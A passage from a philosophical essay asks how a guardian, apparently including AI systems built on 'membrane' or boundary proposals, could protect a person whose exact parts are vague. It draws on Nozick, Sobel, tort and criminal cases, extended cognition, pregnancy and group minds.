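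The algorithm also assigns its labels probabilistically, so a boundary constraint would again need a cut-off. Beck and Ramstead consider a label good if it helps us predict and summarise what we observe, which it can do without marking an exact boundary. They don't claim that their labels have metaphysical significance.

Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, describes a program that looks specifically for agents. Zarncke says that all real boundaries must leak, because an agent that exchanged no information with its surroundings could not learn or cooperate. The program groups variables that share a lot of information into clusters. It then tests whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing up to ε of remaining mutual information. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer clusters.

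This procedure returns one answer for a given set of data and settings, because it puts each variable in exactly one cluster. But the answer is not always the one we want. When simulated agents shared resources or otherwise interacted, the procedure quickly merged them into a single agent. It also counted several solar panels as one agent, because they responded to the sun in the same way. It often mislabeled variables that rarely changed during the recording.

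Merging agents would be a serious mistake for a boundary constraint. If the program treated two people who live together as one agent, a surgeon could move a kidney from one to the other without taking anything out of that agent. Zarncke attributes the merging of interacting agents to a strict tolerance, since such agents do depend on each other. With a larger ε, the program might treat the two people as separate agents, but more boundaries would also pass for each of them.

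## Is it enough to protect any one of the candidates?

If no definition singles out the right candidate, a guardian could pick one and protect it. The candidates for a person are so alike that protecting one may be enough, depending on what the guardian is supposed to prevent.

### Four rules for a guardian

Suppose a patient has ten loose flakes of skin and no other borderline parts. If any combination of flakes may belong to the patient, there are 2^10 = 1,024 candidates. A visitor wants to take some of the flakes, and the guardian could follow any of four rules:

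- The *fixed-candidate rule*: choose one candidate in advance and let nobody take anything from it.
- The *some-candidate rule*: make sure that at least one candidate remains untouched.
- The *every-candidate rule*: make sure that all the candidates remain untouched.
- The *function rule*: protect what all the candidates can do, such as breathe, feel and think, whatever happens to their parts.

A candidate is untouched if it loses none of its parts. Each flake belongs to half of the candidates, so each flake the visitor takes halves the number of untouched candidates. The last column of the table assumes instead that a candidate must include exactly five of the ten flakes, which allows only 252 candidates.

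| Flakes taken | Untouched candidates (any combination) | Untouched candidates (exactly five flakes each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 252 |
| 1 | 512 | 126 |
| 2 | 256 | 56 |
| 3 | 128 | 21 |
| 4 | 64 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 |
| 6 | 16 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

If any combination of flakes is allowed, the core alone is a candidate, and it is still untouched after the visitor has taken all ten flakes. The some-candidate rule therefore protects only the core. The every-candidate rule protects the union of the candidates, because taking even one flake touches 512 of them. The fixed-candidate rule protects the core and whichever flakes belong to the candidate the guardian picks. That could be none of the flakes or all ten, but for most choices it is about half.

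If every candidate must include exactly five flakes, the core alone is no longer a candidate, and guarding it is not enough to satisfy the some-candidate rule. The visitor may take any five of the ten flakes, because the candidate that includes the other five stays intact. But taking six leaves only four, so all 252 candidates lose at least one flake, even though the core is whole.

This has an odd consequence if six visitors take one flake each. After the first five, some candidate is still untouched, but after the sixth, none is. Only the sixth visitor breaks the some-candidate rule, even though that visitor's flake was no more firmly attached than the others.

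### When one candidate is enough

Some harms affect either all of the candidates or none. The 1,024 candidates share a heart and a brain, so if one dies, they all die, and if one is in pain, they all are. The flakes feel nothing and have no function, so the candidates also go blind and recover together. A guardian who saves any one of them from such a harm saves them all, and doesn't need to know which is the patient.

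The candidates also move together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hud Hudson considers a woman called Charlie and supposes that there are millions of people where she is. When she raises her arm, they must all raise theirs. Hudson finds this troubling, because if two people could only ever act alike, we would normally say that at most one of them was acting freely. Whatever this implies about freedom, it makes a guardian's work easier, because restraining or freeing one candidate's arm does the same for all the others.

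In general, protecting one candidate is enough to prevent a given kind of wrong if, whatever happens, either all the candidates suffer that wrong or none does.

Losing a part is different, because a borderline part by definition belongs to some candidates and not to others. If the visitor takes just one borderline flake, some candidates lose a part and others lose nothing. Protecting one candidate against theft protects the others only against the theft of parts they share with it.

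The core parts, which all the candidates share, include everything of much importance. A kidney belongs to the core, so a guardian who stops anyone from taking one candidate's kidney protects it for all 1,024. Protecting one candidate falls short only when an intruder takes only borderline parts. That shortfall matters to anyone who believes in a boundary constraint, because the constraint applies to small crossings as well as large ones, though someone who weighs harms may think it hardly matters.

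The result also applies only to candidates that differ in space, because beings that last for different lengths of time can have different interests even if they share a brain.

The some-candidate rule treats protection like the debt of a horse in Lewis's comparison, so the guardian fulfills the duty if any candidate is untouched at the end. This is a reasonable way to understand a duty to keep the patient alive, because any surviving candidate will do, but a poor way to understand a duty to keep thieves away. If a visitor takes all ten flakes over the patient's protests, the fact that one candidate is still complete hardly excuses the theft.

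### Two guardians who choose differently

The fixed-candidate rule gives definite answers, and a guardian who applies it consistently will never have to change them, but two guardians may choose different candidates. Suppose the patient's day guardian has chosen the candidate with flakes 1 to 5, and the night guardian has chosen the one with flakes 6 to 10. Each lets visitors take the flakes that the other protects. A visitor can therefore take flakes 6 to 10 in the afternoon and flakes 1 to 5 at night, removing all ten without breaking the rule of the guardian on duty.

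If two guardians each choose at random from the 1,024 candidates, they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing the same one. They will disagree about any given flake half the time.

Requiring both guardians' permission would stop the visitor, but it changes the rule, because the visitor may then take nothing that belongs to either guardian's candidate. Four guardians who choose at random leave fewer than one flake in ten unprotected on average, and as more guardians are added, the rule approaches the every-candidate rule. If any one guardian's permission is enough, it approaches the some-candidate rule instead.

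The guardians could also agree on a candidate beforehand, as drivers agree on which side of the road to use. Similarly, Lakin suggests in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* that people might specify or agree on a minimal membrane for each being they value. Agreement would stop the visitor from exploiting the change of shift. However, such a convention can't explain why flake 3 is the patient's and flake 8 is not. Drivers don't need an explanation, because it makes no difference to them which side everyone uses, but the patient may well care about both flakes.

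### Protecting functions instead of parts

The function rule doesn't require choosing a candidate. It forbids stabbing someone and also sealing someone in an airtight room, even though the latter removes no part of anyone. It allows the visitor to take the flakes, since nobody uses them to breathe or think.

But a rule against impairing function permits too much. A visitor who pulls a firmly rooted hair from a sleeping patient impairs no function, though the hair is part of every candidate. Most people can live well with one kidney, so a surgeon who removes a kidney from an unwilling patient under anaesthetic may do little lasting damage to the body's functioning. A rule that treats this as minor lacks what made a boundary constraint attractive.

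A defender could count control over what enters and leaves the body as one of the functions to protect. Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes and causal distance*, describes living boundaries in roughly this way. A bacterium takes in energy through channels in its membrane and keeps toxins out where it can. Lakin thinks an agent tends to live as long as it can control how its environment affects it, and dies when it can't. A surgeon who takes a kidney without consent overrides the patient's control, however healthy the patient is afterwards. So does a visitor who peels off a flake of skin after the patient has said no. Each act overrides the control of every candidate, because they all share the brain that gives or refuses consent.

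As a comment on Lakin's other post points out, viruses generally don't break through a cell's membrane; the cell lets them in, as it lets in nutrients. It is hard to explain why only the virus violates the cell's boundary without mentioning the cell's preferences, which Lakin hoped to leave out of the definition of boundaries. This difficulty is less serious for a patient who can refuse aloud. But a rule based on what the patient refuses is a rule about consent, and it doesn't settle how far from the heart a refusal still counts. For example, the visitor seems free to pick up a flake that fell on the floor yesterday, even if the patient forbids it.

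### Guarding everything that might be part of someone

A cautious guardian may prefer the every-candidate rule, because when it is unclear whether a flake is part of the patient, the safest course is to let nobody take it.

This rule forbids much of ordinary life. A nurse who changes the sheets rubs off flakes of skin attached by a few cells, and so does a stranger who brushes past on a train. Two people's unions can also overlap. When they shake hands, a film of sweat and loose skin lies between their palms, and some of it may be a borderline part of both. When they let go, each bit of the film must come away from at least one of them. If each has a veto over everything in their own union, they can't let go without each other's permission.

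Another commenter on Lakin's post similarly objects that a membrane wide enough to include a being's entire state would keep it safe, but people would then have to pierce one another's membranes all the time. The only way to permit this would be to say that everyone implicitly consents, and then the membrane would make no difference.

Political philosophers know this difficulty from debates about self-ownership, the view that people have rights over their own bodies much like an owner's rights over property. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) describes a line around each individual in "moral space". For followers of John Locke, natural rights determine where the line runs. Nozick asks whether others are forbidden to cross it, or may cross it if they compensate the person inside.

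He notes that the natural-rights tradition sets no minimum harm, so stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. A guardian in this tradition therefore can't dismiss a flake of skin as too small to matter, and has to know whether it is the patient's.

Uncertainty about which candidate is the person makes the problem worse. Suppose Markosian is right that exactly one candidate is the person, as a brute fact. If each of the 1,024 candidates is equally likely to be the person, a visitor who takes one flake has a 1 in 2 chance of taking part of the patient. The chance is 7 in 8 for three flakes and 1,023 in 1,024 for all ten. Nozick asks how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. One possible answer is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size and forbid the act if the result reaches some fixed value. But Nozick thinks the natural-rights tradition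 can't use this answer, because it treats even the theft of a pin as a violation and so has no smallest harm from which to derive the value. Forbidding every risk won't work either. He thinks a society would hardly be free if it forbade every risky action whose possible harm the agent couldn't afford to compensate, because an enormous number of actions carry some risk for others.

### Crossing the line and paying for it

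Nozick therefore allows some boundary crossings if compensation follows. Full compensation leaves the person no worse off than if the crossing had not happened. The choice of candidate would then hardly matter. A patient who loses a dead flake is normally no worse off, so the visitor owes next to nothing whether or not the flake was part of the patient.

Nozick doesn't want to extend this to every crossing. If anyone could break your arm and then pay for it, people would live in fear, even if they knew they would be compensated. He also points out that such a system uses people as means, and that it may be impossible to compensate for some injuries. Among crossings that cause no fear, he allows only those for which getting consent in advance is impossible or very costly. Passengers on a crowded train can't negotiate with everyone they might brush against, but the visitor at the bedside can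 ask. Nozick's restrictions would therefore allow the passengers' contact but not the visitor's if the flake is inside the line, so the choice of candidate does matter for the visitor.

Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, argues that Nozick has no good grounds for these restrictions. For example, if victims are unhappy that the person who crosses the line gets all the benefit, the crosser can pay them more instead of being forbidden to cross. Sobel also thinks that allowing crossings for payment turns the line from a prohibition into a way of calculating how well off others must leave you.

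Sobel imagines a pollutant that people produce by driving, flying, mowing the lawn and making toasters. Its only effect is to make skin itch once a year, in proportion to how much has landed on it. If people own their skin, and the size of a harm makes no difference to how strongly their rights protect them against it, then it takes as much social good to justify causing a slight itch as to justify taking somebody's spare kidney. Since the pollutant lands on a great many people, much of the world's economy would have to stop. Sobel concludes that such a view would give each of us something "too close to veto power" over what other people do.

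The same problem arises with an ordinary car. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Trivial Rights Infringements* (2016) describes a driver whose exhaust leaves a few particles in a neighbour's lungs. If the neighbour refuses to accept them at any price, the driver has to stay at home. Anyone who accepts an exceptionless rule against crossing people's boundaries faces this problem. As the post's subtitle notes, that includes people who aren't libertarians.

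Michael Otsuka tries to avoid such results by narrowing the right. On his view, self-ownership forbids others to use your body intentionally as a means to their ends, but it doesn't forbid every unintended intrusion. An every-candidate rule with this restriction would permit what the nurse and the passengers do, and would still stop a visitor who wanted the flakes for an experiment. Sobel objects that this makes the right too narrow. Suppose I blow up my house to build a new one, knowing that the blast will destroy part of your body. I am not using you for anything, so Otsuka's right doesn't protect you. A guardian could therefore apply his restriction to loose flakes but not to kidneys.

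Sobel prefers to make protection proportional to how much an infringement matters. An act that does N units of harm might need to produce at least, say, 20N units of good to be permissible, though Sobel admits that no single number will fit all our intuitions. This protection is still a right, because it holds even when overriding it would do somewhat more good. On this view, you may borrow my tennis racket without asking to save a life, but you may not take my kidney for the same purpose. In a companion essay, *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, Sobel argues that nobody is willing to accept the consequences of strong protection against even trivial infringements.

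On Sobel's view, the day guardian and the night guardian disagree much less. Suppose that losing a flake does a thousandth of a unit of harm, and losing a kidney does a thousand units. Both guardians would demand 20,000 units of good for the kidney. For flake 3, the day guardian would demand 0.02 units and the night guardian none. So the more closely a rule's demands follow the amount of harm, the less it matters which candidate the guardian has chosen. But a completely harmless intrusion then needs no justification, unless we count the intrusion itself as a harm.

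In a footnote about risk, Nozick suggests that starting with a continuous scale and then asking where to draw a line may be a mistake, because almost any answer will look arbitrary. A better theory might use considerations of a different kind to draw the line. He knew of no satisfactory theory that did this for risks, but courts have done something like it for the edge of the body.

### A dinner plate and a ponytail

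Emmit Fisher, a mathematician who worked for NASA, was queuing for a buffet lunch at a hotel club in Houston when the club's manager snatched the plate from his hand and shouted that he could not eat there because he was Black. The manager did not touch Fisher's body, and Fisher did not say he had feared injury. An appeal court found no assault, but in *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel, Inc.*, Justice Greenhill (1967) of the Texas Supreme Court ruled that snatching the plate was a *battery*, the legal wrong of intentional and unpermitted contact with another person. Fisher received $400 for humiliation and indignity and $500 as a penalty for malice.

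The court relied on the principle that battery law protects a person's dignity as well as the body. The protection therefore extends to clothing, a cane or anything else so closely connected with the body that people customarily regard it as part of the person. A dinner plate isn't part of any candidate for being Fisher, so the court protected more than the union of the candidates. It did not forbid all contact with this larger zone, and a waiter who bumped into the plate by accident would not have committed battery. The manager did because he snatched it intentionally and in an offensive manner.

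This combination works better than the every-candidate rule, which protects a smaller zone against any taking. It also makes the choice of candidate unimportant in the flake case. Suppose the visitor contemptuously peels off flake 3. The visitor has taken a part of each of the 512 candidates that include the flake, and something attached to each of the other 512. Either way, this is offensive contact with part of the person or something closely connected with the person. All the candidates suffer this wrong, so a guardian who protects any one of them against it protects them all.

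The edge of the zone is still vague. It is unclear whether Fisher's plate would have counted if he had put it down for a moment, or whether a fallen hair on someone's collar is closely connected with them. But a court can decide such cases by asking what people customarily treat as part of a person and whether the act was insulting, without deciding which particles make up the plaintiff.

An English case concerned a different offence and a part of the body that was certainly attached but not alive. In April 2005, Michelle Tether went to the home of her former partner, Michael Smith, and woke him. He pushed her onto the bed, sat on her and cut off her ponytail with kitchen scissors. Prosecutors charged him with assault occasioning actual bodily harm, but the magistrates held that he had no case to answer because there was no bruise, bleeding or cut to the skin. On appeal, his lawyer argued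 that hair above the scalp is dead tissue, which nobody can harm.

The appeal court rejected this. In *The Director of Public Prosecutions v Michael Ross Smith*, Sir Igor Judge (2006) held that attached hair, alive or dead, is "an attribute and part of the human body". He added that a person's hair is bound up with their identity and autonomy, though he said the decision did not depend on the mention of autonomy. The word "actual" excludes harm too trivial to be significant, but cutting off a substantial part of someone's hair can qualify. Police Professional's *ABH and sexual offences* (2006) says the ruling is probably correct, for example where someone forcibly shaves a whole head, but criticises the use of this charge for cutting off a ponytail.

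The ruling is somewhat hard to square with the function rule, since Tether could do everything without her ponytail that she could do with it. It also shows how a minimum affects the candidates. Suppose the law required the loss of at least 1,000 hairs, and an attacker cut off 1,500 rooted hairs and ten loose ones. Every candidate would lose between 1,500 and 1,510 hairs, so the attacker would have committed the offence whichever candidate was the person. The choice of candidate would matter only if the attacker had cut between 990 and 999 rooted hairs along with the ten loose ones.

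A minimum therefore only moves the disagreement among the candidates, from thefts of loose hairs alone to cases just short of the minimum, where the attacker has plainly done something wrong already. English law has another offence for those cases, common assault, which doesn't require bodily harm. Nobody disputed that the magistrates could have convicted Smith of it.

Judge's test of attachment does not settle whether the loose hair is part of the person. A hair held in place only by its neighbours is attached in one sense and not in another, and the court had no reason to consider it. No court is likely to have a reason unless someone brings a case about a single loose hair, and even then the question would probably be whether the defendant had laid hands on someone, not what became of the hair.

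### What the metaphysics changes

The replies to the problem of the many favour different rules for taking parts.

If Markosian's brute facts or Squires's substantial forms leave only one real candidate, the fixed-candidate rule is correct, but a guardian who chooses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing the right one. The same is true under epistemicism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as the view that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot know.

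Several theories support protecting the union. If being a person is a maximal property and the candidate with all ten flakes is eligible, that candidate is the person. Hudson's account of parthood at a region gives the same result on the same condition, and Bynoe and Jones's Experiencer is the union by definition. The Encyclopedia mentions that Thomas Sattig similarly takes a mountain to be the largest fusion of its candidates, but objects that what counts as a candidate is still vague and somewhat arbitrary. Someone protecting the union would face the same problem at its outer edge.

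Someone who accepts that there are many persons in the bed has a more direct reason to follow the every-candidate rule. On that view, a visitor who takes one flake takes a part from 512 persons, each of whom has a claim. Counting them as one because they are almost identical doesn't cancel any of those claims. Guarding one candidate and everything almost identical to it doesn't help either, because what this protects can depend on which candidate the guardian starts with.

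Other replies leave the choice open. On Jones's view, all the candidates constitute the same person, so there is only one person to protect, but the rule still has to specify which of the 1,024 collections of matter the visitor must leave alone. If parthood comes in degrees, the guardian has to choose a cut-off. Requiring degree 1 protects only the core, and accepting any degree above 0 protects the union. A nihilist who protects particles arranged like a person must still choose among the same four rules. So must someone who thinks that people are immaterial souls, because no flake is part of a soul and the guardian needs a rule for the soul's body.

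Supervaluation clarifies the choice between the core and the union. If the visitor has taken one flake, "The visitor took a part of the patient" is true on 512 precisifications and false on the other 512, so it is neither true nor false. It is still neither if the visitor has taken all ten, because it is false on the one precisification that makes the core the patient. A guardian who forbids only what is definitely a crossing therefore follows the some-candidate rule, and one who permits only what is definitely not a crossing follows the every-candidate rule. If every candidate must include exactly five flakes, the sentence becomes definitely true when the visitor takes a sixth flake, although none of the six was definitely part of anyone.

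## What if the candidates differ by more than a few particles?

The patient's candidates differed by at most ten flakes of skin, so a guardian who protected any one of them protected nearly everything that mattered to the others. Sometimes there are only a few candidates and they differ greatly, like Fred's house with and without its garage. A person might be a whole organism or only its brain, and might or might not include a laptop or a fetus. These candidates are not almost identical, and an intruder can seriously damage one without touching the other.

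### The brain and the whole organism

A surgeon who takes a kidney from an unwilling patient crosses the boundary of the whole organism but not of its brain. If the patient is the brain, the surgeon has stolen something the patient was using but has not removed any part of the patient.

The brain is a serious candidate because it seems able to think by itself. Cutter imagines Brainy, an exact physical duplicate of your brain that a computer stimulates in a vat. If physicalism is true, Brainy is presumably conscious, because something in that vat is conscious and there is no better candidate. Consciousness seems intrinsic, so your brain must be conscious too. Yet you are not your brain, and there is only one conscious being in your chair. These claims can't all be true, and Cutter rejects physicalism.

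One could answer that you *are* your brain. You would then weigh about three pounds, and you might still exist in a jar after your death. Defenders of this view can treat "I weigh 150 pounds" as loose talk, like a driver's "I'm touching the curb". Cutter agrees that the objection about weight is inconclusive but offers a better one. Your brain minus one neuron passes the same test, provided the computer makes up for the missing neuron, and you are certainly not your brain minus one neuron. So the original problem of the many arises again for the brain, with a rival candidate for each neuron that could be left out.

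On another view, you are the organism, but only your brain is conscious in its own right, and you are conscious in the derivative sense that you have a conscious part. Roderick Chisholm found this hard to believe, because if I feel sad, surely nothing else is feeling sad for me. Cutter doesn't rule the view out. But it would leave a guardian in an odd position, because the organism that owns the kidneys would feel pain only through its brain, which feels the pain directly but has no kidneys.

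Sider's claim that consciousness is maximal favours the organism, because the brain lies inside a larger conscious being. Cutter's objection to that claim applies here as it did to the loose flakes. Van Inwagen doesn't have to choose between the brain and the organism, since he believes in organisms but not in brains, only in particles arranged like a brain. A dualist can say that the laws of nature give consciousness to the whole animal while it is intact, and to the brain if it is put in a vat.

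Guarding the organism protects the brain from anything that enters the body from outside, but not from what is already inside the body. A lung tumour that spreads to the brain, for example, crosses the brain's boundary without crossing the organism's. A guardian of the brain would try to stop the tumour but would allow a surgeon to remove a kidney. The some-candidate rule requires only that one candidate stay untouched, so it would allow a thief to take everything except the brain.

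### The body and its devices

According to the *hypothesis of extended cognition*, an object outside the body can be part of someone's thinking if the person and the object interact closely enough. Carter and Palermos argue in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* that, if this is true, deliberately damaging such an object can be a personal assault. Their test is whether the person and the object continually influence each other. A blind person's cane passes this test and a laptop can, but a shopping list fails because it only supplies information.

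In one of Carter and Palermos's examples, the same malware wrecks two laptops. One is brand new, while the other's owner has spent two years arranging folders, shortcuts and notifications until the machine fits the way they work. They think only the second owner has been assaulted. The hacker has crossed the boundary of the owner-with-laptop but not the organism's, since the organism may have been asleep in another town.

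Carter and Palermos also discuss the artist Neil Harbisson, who was born able to see only in shades of grey. An antenna fixed to his skull turns colours into sounds. In 2004 he persuaded the UK Passport Agency to let him wear it in his passport photograph, on the grounds that it was part of his body. In 2012 police officers who thought he was filming them tried to pull it off. Suppose they had damaged it so that he heard the wrong colours, but had not otherwise hurt him. Carter and Palermos argue that only a prejudice in favour of flesh could lead anyone to call this mere property damage. But the example doesn't fully support their argument, because grabbing an antenna attached to someone's skull would probably be battery even if the antenna were not part of him, just as snatching Fisher's dinner plate was. The malware case is a better test because the hacker never goes near the owner.

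Carter and Palermos answer the objection that devices are replaceable by arguing that good bionic limbs would make arms replaceable too, and cutting off an arm would still be an assault. They add that the brain rewires itself to work with a device, so recovery may one day take as long as physiotherapy. They concede that a new laptop and a backup can now restore most people within hours, and they worry more about attacks on the backups and online accounts.

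Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, objects that their test counts too much as part of the mind. Ruiz Rivera also argues that "extended assault" is either a new name for the same wrong or depends on the mistaken belief that the right against assault protects us more strongly than the right against property damage. This seems correct if we are weighing harms, because losing two years' work is equally bad whatever we call it. The name matters more under a boundary constraint. If a laptop is part of its owner, it is like the kidney in Sobel's comparison rather than the tennis racket, and the police may not seize it without consent, even to prevent a murder.

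Chatterjee, in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, would nevertheless have the law treat interference with such objects as akin to battery or false imprisonment. Capriati (2026), reviewing a later book by Palermos in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, doubts that manipulating someone's device should have the same legal consequences as manipulating their mind through torture. The contents of a phone are already words, pictures and sounds that anyone can copy, whereas thoughts may never fit completely into language. This is a good reason to protect phones less than brains, but it doesn't show that phones aren't parts of people, since we also protect fingernails less than brains, and fingernails are parts of people.

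American law has given phones special protection without deciding whether they are parts of people. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned a conviction because the police had searched an arrested man's phone without a warrant. The police may search an arrested person's pockets without one. Chief Justice John Roberts remarked that a visitor from Mars might think phones were a feature of human anatomy. Carter and Palermos welcome the ruling but acknowledge that it doesn't make damaging a phone an assault.

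### Pregnancy

A fetus is either part of the organism that carries it or merely inside that organism. The second answer is called the *containment view*, and two of its defenders compare the fetus to a tub of yogurt in a refrigerator. Kingma observes in *Were You a Part of Your Mother?* that most philosophers assume this view without much argument.

Kingma defends the *parthood view* with four criteria that biologists and philosophers use to decide what belongs to an organism. The pregnant organism regulates the fetus's temperature and chemistry along with its own. Its metabolism adapts to the fetus; for example, its heart pumps more blood. The two are physically continuous, because the placenta grows directly into the wall of the womb. Finally, the pregnant organism's immune system tolerates the fetus.

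A tapeworm might meet some of these criteria, but it exploits its host, whereas carrying a fetus is how a mammal reproduces. The fetus's different genes don't exclude it either, since a transplanted kidney becomes part of the recipient despite having different genes. Maximality is a more serious obstacle. If no cat is part of a cat, and a feline fetus is a cat, then the fetus can't be part of its mother. Kingma answers that philosophers adopted maximality to avoid counting many cats where there is one. If a pregnant cat and her one fetus are both cats, there are only two cats on the mat, so pregnancy may be an exception to the principle. This is a fair answer, because nobody had pregnancy in mind when proposing the principle.

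Kingma's conclusion concerns organisms, and she emphasises that it has no moral consequences by itself. A fetus could be part of its mother and also be an organism or a person in its own right. But the conclusion affects where the mother's boundary lies. Suppose a pregnant woman lets a doctor pass a needle into her womb to sample the fluid around the fetus, but forbids the doctor to draw fetal blood, and the doctor draws some anyway. On the parthood view, the doctor has taken a part of her, while on the containment view, the doctor has defied her wishes and taken something from another organism inside her. Kingma notes that discussions of bodily autonomy usually assume separate bodies, and she leaves open how rights to bodily autonomy apply when one body is part of another.

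*Pregnant Thinkers* raises a puzzle for the parthood view. If the fetus is part of the woman, there is also a smaller thinking being, consisting of everything in her except the fetus. Late in pregnancy, these two candidates differ by several kilograms. Maximality would normally rule out the smaller one because it is a large part of a thinker. But a late-term fetus has a mental life of its own, and it too is part of the larger thinker. A rule that no part of a conscious being is conscious would therefore imply that the fetus has no experiences.

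### Cells, persons and countries

Critch's notion of a boundary covers much more than people. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]* quotes a list that includes a cell's membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a national border. Many of these boundaries lie inside one another, and an act can cross one without crossing the next. A foreign trawler can enter a country's waters without touching anyone's skin, and a policeman can beat a citizen without crossing a national border. Jan Kulveit, another AI-safety researcher, has called such *hierarchical agency* a missing piece in AI alignment.

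Davidad accepts an uncomfortable consequence of guarding only the person. He expects that his plan could let an AI system prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, but probably not deaths from cancer, because a cancer grows inside the person's Markov blanket and so crosses no boundary that the system guards. Treating the cancer without the patient's consent would cross that boundary. A patient who wants treatment can consent to it, which removes the conflict, but the rule still gives the system no reason to offer treatment and no permission to treat someone who can't consent.

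A guardian of individual cells would have a reason to act against a tumour, because tumours invade healthy tissue. But tumour cells have membranes too, so a guardian who protected every membrane would have to forbid chemotherapy, which kills both healthy and cancerous cells.

Whether a virus violates a boundary when it enters a cell also depends on the level. When someone breathes in a virus on a train, it crosses the person's boundary once. It then spreads from cell to cell, crossing a new cell's boundary each time but not the person's again. A difficulty remains at the level of the cell, because cells let viruses in. Some cancers begin with a virus, so a guardian of the person might have to fight the infection and then, decades later, stand by while the tumour grows.

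### Neither one person nor several

In the cases so far, it has been clear what is at each level. In *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) describe a system in which even the number of persons is unsettled. A computer called Aleph orbits a planet and stays in constant contact with 200 humanoid robots on the surface. They assume that computers can be conscious and that consciousness depends on how information flows. If Aleph does all the thinking, there is one mind with 200 sets of eyes. If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph only relays messages, there are 200 minds. If Aleph and the robots all think for themselves and merely exchange messages, there are 201 minds.

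The hard cases lie in between. Suppose a robot called A3 forms a plan to pick one flower while Aleph sends it a plan to pick another. Each plan has a strength, say 3.4 for A3's and 2.6 for Aleph's, and A3 acts on the stronger plan, regardless of its source. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think a system with enough connections of this kind is neither definitely one person nor definitely many. If A3 jumps into a volcano on Aleph's instructions, it may be unclear whether someone has committed suicide on another's orders or a single person has sacrificed something like a limb.

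Suppose a technician erases A3's memories with Aleph's agreement, although A3 objects. If there is one person, that person has agreed to lose some memories, perhaps with mixed feelings. If there are 201 people, the technician has done something terrible to one of them without consent.

Supervaluation helps less here than it did with the loose flakes. "There is exactly one person here" was true whichever flakes belonged to the patient. For Aleph and the robots, that sentence is true on some ways of making "person" exact and false on others, so we can say only that there is at least one person to protect.

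Schwitzgebel and Nelson consider several ways of resisting this. Someone could count bodies, but they are interested in persons as thinkers, and a fast radio link can join thinking that happens in different bodies. Someone could also say that the system changes suddenly as the connections increase, but they see no reason to expect such a change at exactly the point where many persons become one. Or the number of conscious beings might always be definite, even if the wiring changes smoothly. In reply, they imagine 200 robots that each get 999,999 experiences from a shared processor and have one faint experience of their own. A switch turns the private experiences off. Either 200 minds become one when almost nothing in anybody's experience has changed, or 200 minds remain with exactly the same experiences. Neither result is attractive, though someone who is convinced, like Segal, that consciousness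 has no borderline cases could accept one of them.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that conjoined twins with connected brains, people with split brains and people with multiple personalities might also be neither definitely one person nor definitely two. For these people, uncertainty about whose consent is needed could affect medical decisions.

### Levels, purposes and the person's own say

When the candidates differ this much, protecting only one of them can leave a kidney, a fetus or someone's memories unprotected. Protecting every candidate is no better, because it would also protect any tumour that one of them includes.

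A guardian could protect several levels and rank them, with the person above both cells and groups. Chemotherapy is then permissible if the patient agrees, and a country may not sacrifice a citizen for its own benefit. But a ranking works only once we know what is at each level, and it doesn't determine whether the person is the organism or the brain, or whether A3 is a person or a limb. If a fetus is both part of a woman and a person, she and the fetus are on the same level, and the ranking doesn't settle a conflict between them. Minimising the total number of crossings at all levels, without a ranking, would turn the constraint into a way of weighing harms, and the tens of trillions of cells in one body would outweigh all eight billion or so human beings.

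Perhaps the choice of candidate should depend on the purpose of the protection. Biologists already work this way. Grose, in *Evolutionary Versus Physiological Individuals*, argues that mother and fetus are two individuals by evolutionary criteria but one by physiological and immunological criteria. Likewise, a phone could count as part of its owner when the police want to search it but not when somebody drops it. But people disagree about purposes. A surgeon who wants the kidney could argue that we protect people to keep their minds working, and that one kidney is enough for that. Somebody would have to fix the purpose in advance, and most of the moral argument would then be about the purpose instead of the boundary.

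The person's own view could also decide which candidate has the boundary. Harbisson regards the antenna as part of his body, and the passport office deferred to him. Kingma mentions David Kovacs's view that a person's parts depend on what that person believes. She doubts that anything similar holds for organisms, since a rat's parts presumably don't depend on psychological or social facts. A guardian could still follow people's beliefs when deciding what to protect, without claiming that those beliefs determine what their parts are. This would work well for devices. It could also let the pregnant woman decide whether the doctor took a part of her, although it couldn't settle what anyone owes the fetus.

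Deferring to people's own views of their boundaries would need limits, or they could make a neighbour's garden part of themselves by declaring it so. Carter and Palermos's test of mutual influence might supply one, since a person and a neighbour's garden rarely influence each other that closely. It is harder to know whom to ask. An organism and its brain give the same answer because they speak with the same mouth, but a fetus can't answer. If A3 claims to be a person and Aleph calls A3 a limb, we can't defer to the person's own view until we have decided whether A3 is a person.
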